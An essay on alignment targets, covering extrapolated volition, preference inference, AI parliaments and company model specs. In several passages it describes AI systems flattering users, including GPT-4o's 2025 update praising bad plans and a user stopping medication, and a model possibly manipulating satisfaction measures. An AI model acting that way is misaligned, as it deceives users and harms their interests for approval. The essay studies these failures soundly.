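Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. In fact it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition", and he wants a superintelligent machine to work out the volition of humankind roughly as follows:

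1. Give people the facts they lack, such as which box holds the diamond.
2. Give them more time to think and more ability to do it well.
3. Make them more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred hates Steve and plans to kill him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred faded, the machine should not count it as part of his volition.
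4. Let them develop and argue together, because nobody forms values alone in a padded cell.
5. Compare the results, act where they agree, and leave matters open where they don't.

People's volitions also determine which of their desires the machine should include, and the machine can replace the whole procedure if people would prefer a different one.

Agreement here is not a majority vote. A strong, settled wish of 10% of people can outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%, and the machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (He changed his mind about some of these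 rules within two days and added a note calling the essay obsolete.)

Yudkowsky objects to giving a machine a list of principles, because no list could cover the hundreds of drives in human psychology, and any list would preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes ancient Greeks who tell a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle. They might have avoided this mistake if they had asked it to do what they would want after learning and thinking more.

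The proposal is neutral between hedonism and pluralism. If the arguments for hedonism would convince every open-minded person who considered them, the improved versions of ourselves would be hedonists and the machine would maximise pleasure. Yudkowsky thinks such a unifying theory is unlikely to exist.

Muehlhauser and Helm, who used the Golem Genie to show how simple goals go wrong, recommend aiming at what philosophers call ideal preferences. They start from desires about desires. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and a sociopath who has read about altruism may wish that he wanted to help people. They hope that reflection would remove such conflicts, simplify people's values and bring them closer together. For example, if two people who worship different gods learned that neither god exists, they would have less to disagree about. Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that the part of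 the brain that plans towards goals may contain a consistent set of values that habits hide. That suggestion is speculative, and a person's considered values might conflict just as much as their habits do.

### Whose preferences, and how much improvement

Yudkowsky would include everybody now alive, because he thinks programmers deserve no more say than anyone else. He imagines well-meaning terrorists who are building a superintelligence and ask what advice they would give an American atheist in their position. They can't expect him to follow the Qur'an, so their best advice is to include all of humanity, and they should take that advice themselves.

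This leaves out animals, unless people would come to care about them. Yudkowsky says that the volitions of people alive today could decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round, and on Arbital he suggests that a small group strongly opposed to cruelty should be enough to prevent it. A hedonistic utilitarian will find this unsatisfactory, because on that view a hen's pain is bad whether or not any human, however well informed, would object to it.

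It is also unclear what counts as an improvement. Suppose a woman from a strict religious community would give up her faith after ten years of studying philosophy but become more devout after ten years in a convent. Both would give her more knowledge and time to think. Someone has to choose between them, which seems to require the values that the procedure was supposed to discover. Yudkowsky admits on Arbital that even phrases like "know more" seem to depend on values. Dale and Saad add that evolutionary debunking arguments could affect which preferences count as rational, so the dispute over whether such arguments discredit friendship but spare pleasure would come up again.

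A longer extrapolation may correct more of the woman's mistakes, but it also gives her less reason to regard the result as what she wants. Yudkowsky distinguishes a volition she would accept as soon as someone explained it, one she would accept only after a long education, and one her present self could not understand. He thinks people helping their friends should stop at the first, but he allows the machine to go further, partly because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives.

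Nobody knows how far people's volitions would agree. Yudkowsky expects nearly everyone to want not to be turned into paperclips, but they may never agree about pizza toppings, in which case the machine should let them eat what they like. Some disagreements, however, affect everybody. Even after perfect reflection, Carlsmith's friends might want a universe full of bliss and Yudkowsky might not. They could divide the galaxies, unless one side thought the other's plan was an atrocity.

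Even one person's preferences may be inconsistent. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A machine could offer all three at once and see which she takes, give her the one she would enjoy most, or ask what she would want after learning that her preferences are circular. These methods might produce three different pizzas. Yudkowsky now recommends extrapolated volition only to people who are extremely confident that they can give a machine a complicated aim, and thinks the first powerful AI should do limited tasks instead.

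### Whether preference satisfaction is a third reduction

A guest essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that a machine should simply satisfy preferences. Critics often reject a moral theory because a machine that followed it strictly would do something nobody wants. The essay argues that a machine that satisfied preferences would avoid that outcome because nobody wants it. The essay rejects hedonism because pleasure seems impossible to define for every kind of mind without referring to what that mind prefers.

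But preferences are hard to define too. The essay attributes weaker preferences to mice, still weaker ones to bacteria, and perhaps some to objects that aren't alive. A human body contains roughly 38 trillion bacteria. If each mattered a trillionth as much as a person, the bacteria in one patient would together matter as much as 38 people, and a doctor would need a very strong reason to kill them with antibiotics.

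The view that friendship, knowledge and pleasure are good only because somebody wants them reduces worth to one thing, as the other two views do, but it doesn't reduce people's motives. A father who sits up with his sick daughter wants her to recover, and saying that he prefers her recovery only redescribes that desire. Because the view leaves people's many aims as they are, it is easier to accept than hedonism. But it implies that getting what you want is always good for you. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger on a train and wanting her to recover from an illness. If she recovers years later and he never hears of it, his preference is satisfied, but his life doesn't seem any better.

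In AI research, preferences have mostly been a way of representing values rather than a theory of what is good. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to this use as well. They describe a common method for inferring values from behaviour, in which the probability that someone chooses an option c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is how much the person expects to value option c, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values more. Suppose tea is worth one unit more to Ann than coffee. She picks tea half the time if β is 0, 73% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 3. A program can reverse this calculation to infer her values from her choices.

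But the same choices also fit other values. If β is −1 and *coffee* is worth one unit more to Ann, she will still pick tea 73% of the time, because she tends to choose what she values less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out such absurd readings. The program needs assumptions about people that it can't get from watching their choices.

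Children sometimes choose what they don't want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test with two trays, one holding five treats and the other two. A child points at one tray and gets the treats on the other. Many three-year-olds understand this rule but still point at the tray with five treats, so they get two. A program that assumed they chose what they wanted would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

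Giving each option a single number also implies that, of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Suppose a student can't decide between law and music and thinks neither career is better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using several numbers instead. If law scores 8 for security and 3 for creativity, and music scores 4 and 7, a raise that lifts law's security score to 8.1 still leaves music ahead on creativity. This describes the student better, but it doesn't settle what she or a machine should choose, which was Sidgwick's complaint about pluralism.

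Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A record of a choice omits the reasons, and without them it is hard to know what the person would want if circumstances changed. Sotala gives the example of American law, which traditionally held that a landowner owned all the space above his land. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress made the airways public and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946, presumably because landowners lost little that they cared about. Someone who knew only the old preference, and not its purpose, could not have made that judgement.

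Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that carry positive or negative feeling because they cover situations in which we received rewards in the past. We then value those situations for their own sake, much as Mill said people come to value money. Both accounts trace our values to something close to pleasure, but neither makes it the object of those values.

### What researchers mean by values

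Most researchers who try to align AI with human values don't say what values are. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising some measure of utility. Only a few identified whose values they addressed.

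Some of these figures are unsurprising given how Smart and colleagues chose their papers. They began with four influential papers, mostly about training models on human feedback, and selected from the most cited papers that referred to those four. The survey therefore describes one popular approach better than it describes all thinking about AI and values.

Smart and colleagues also argue that this approach commits researchers to monism, the view that there is only one value, but that seems too strong. A pluralist who can rank every combination of friendship and knowledge can represent her ranking by giving each combination a number, just as a shop can put prices on both bread and soap. She can still believe that there are several values, as long as she accepts that they can all be compared. Smart and colleagues' annotators agreed only 54% of the time about whether a paper was monist or pluralist,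 compared with 89% on whether it treated values as measurable, which suggests that the papers are often unclear on this point.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good tax adviser, for instance, doesn't help a client cheat, however strongly the client prefers it. People who disagree about why health matters may still agree about how a medical assistant should behave, but they won't always. They may disagree about whether it should tell a patient something that will make her miserable, because that depends partly on whether knowledge is good for her apart from how it makes her feel.

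### A parliament of machines

Dale and Saad worry that an AI system could suddenly change its values after encountering an evolutionary debunking argument. For example, it might accept that people think early death is bad only because natural selection made them think so, and stop trying to prevent early deaths. Making the system ignore all such arguments would be difficult, and some of them may be right. Dale and Saad therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. Members that are open to different arguments are unlikely to all make the same mistake, and if the parliament fails to act, people can usually correct that later.

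In the simplest example, the parliament has three members, all copies of a language model. Developers train one to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. To test them, researchers would present false evidence discrediting the origin of the belief that early death is bad. They would then ask the members to vote on killing an invented person in exchange for a small increase in the parliament's budget. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no.

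If each of the three members had an independent one in ten chance of being fooled, all three would be fooled only once in a thousand tests. But copies of the same model may share weaknesses, which could raise the risk to nearly one in ten. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' design and training and keeping them from discussing the vote, although separate models that learned from the same text might still have much in common.

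Dale and Saad don't require any of the three members to be a hedonist, but their utilitarian could be one. If the vote must be unanimous, she could stop the others from sacrificing happiness to build a monument, but she could not make them fill a galaxy with tiny blissful minds. She might not help the person in the test, because she could consider a painless death worthwhile if it allowed more pleasure elsewhere. The other two members would have to prevent it. The rule could also work against her, since any member could block a plan to relieve suffering, and the suffering would continue while they disagreed. Dale and Saad accept that their approach is less suitable where delay is dangerous, as in driving.

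In an older version by Nick Bostrom, each moral theory gets influence in proportion to how likely it seems to be true, and its delegates bargain. Someone who is 30% confident in hedonism would give it 30 seats out of 100, and the hedonists might give way on monuments in return for support on pain relief. The result depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with a serious objection to letting a randomly chosen delegate decide everything in that case. Suppose 99% of delegates would create a future worth 1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of failure is then

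0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is worse than an empty universe. To avoid that risk, the 99% might have to give the 1% almost everything they asked for.

### What language models change

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that commandments would be useless for a machine because people rely on a shared psychology to understand them. This objection is weaker for language models, because they learn from human writing, which includes stories about wishes that go wrong and arguments about the experience machine. Developers can therefore describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, and since 2022 Anthropic has used models to judge answers against written principles during training.

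But as METR's tests of o3 showed, a model can understand what people want without acting on it. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. This process reinforces high-scoring answers whether or not they help people. If people tend to prefer answers that flatter them, training will encourage flattery, even in a model that could explain well why flattery is bad for people. This kind of training can substitute approval for help, much as Hibbard's machine substituted smiles for happiness.

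### What the companies ask for

The companies' published instructions address this danger. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate requests, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they do us good. Claude may let a user depend on it if she would endorse this on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. This is a modest use of ideal preferences, close to the kind of extrapolation that Yudkowsky thought friends could safely make.

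Anthropic also asks Claude not to tell even the white lies most people accept, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only himself, Claude should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic writes that by "good" it means whatever people normally mean by the word, and doesn't define it as pleasure, preference or anything else. This fits Moore's view that "good" can't be defined, but it leaves a great deal to the model's judgement.

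OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models to give constructive criticism instead of empty praise, and not to change their account of the facts to suit the user's opinion. When a legal activity risks harming only the user, it asks them to explain the risks and then generally help a user who is determined to go ahead. OpenAI also forbids its models to set out to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to. Unlike a machine that maximises happiness everywhere, a model that follows this rule doesn't treat even the best aim as sufficient reason to act.

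These documents describe what the companies want, not how their models behave. Smart and colleagues complain that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives based on the company's claims about the models' values, without independent evaluation.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything, including bad business ideas. One posted a ChatGPT reply that congratulated the user on stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

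In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. The company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

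OpenAI had not decided that pleasing people was the only good, and the ratings were one signal among several. But a thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at the time. The user with the bad business idea may be delighted with the answer tonight, then furious in a year when he has lost his savings. On Yudkowsky's account, he is like Fred with the wrong box, because he thinks he wants encouragement but actually wants a successful business.

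It is sometimes hard to distinguish what people value from what they like. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, and so many users protested that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. Some of them may have missed the flattery that remained in GPT-4o. Others had found the model helpful or thought of it as a friend, and it would be presumptuous to assume that they would all change their minds on reflection.

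### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can say that the flattering update doesn't count against her view, because it maximised the wrong quantity. Suppose praise for the business plan gives the user 2 units of pleasure tonight but leads him to invest his savings, with an even chance of a failure that reduces his pleasure by 40 units over the rest of his life. The expected value of the praise is then 2 − 20 = −18, and honest criticism would have been better even if it ruined his evening. She can defend autonomy similarly, since people usually know more about what they enjoy than a company does, and most hate being managed.

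Measuring happiness over a whole life is much harder than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because developers can't wait fifty years to find out whether an answer was good. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but a model could influence that too, perhaps by persuading the man that losing his savings had been a valuable adventure. Satisfaction is also not quite the right measure for a hedonist, because it can rise much more than happiness does, as it did for the Swedish lottery winners. If people's feelings adjust to their circumstances, a model that helped someone find a better job might get little credit for it.

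Pluralists have these measurement problems too, because nobody knows how to measure friendship or knowledge either. The two views differ more clearly in cases where honesty brings no happiness later. Suppose a dying woman asks a model whether the novel she spent thirty years writing is any good, and it isn't. Praise would please her, and she will not live long enough to suffer for believing it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should find something kind and true to say without calling the book a masterpiece. A hedonist can agree if she thinks people would doubt a model's praise once they knew it lied to the dying. Anthropic gives a similar reason, that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them, but it also treats honesty as part of good character. If kind lies did not damage trust, the hedonist would have to recommend them.
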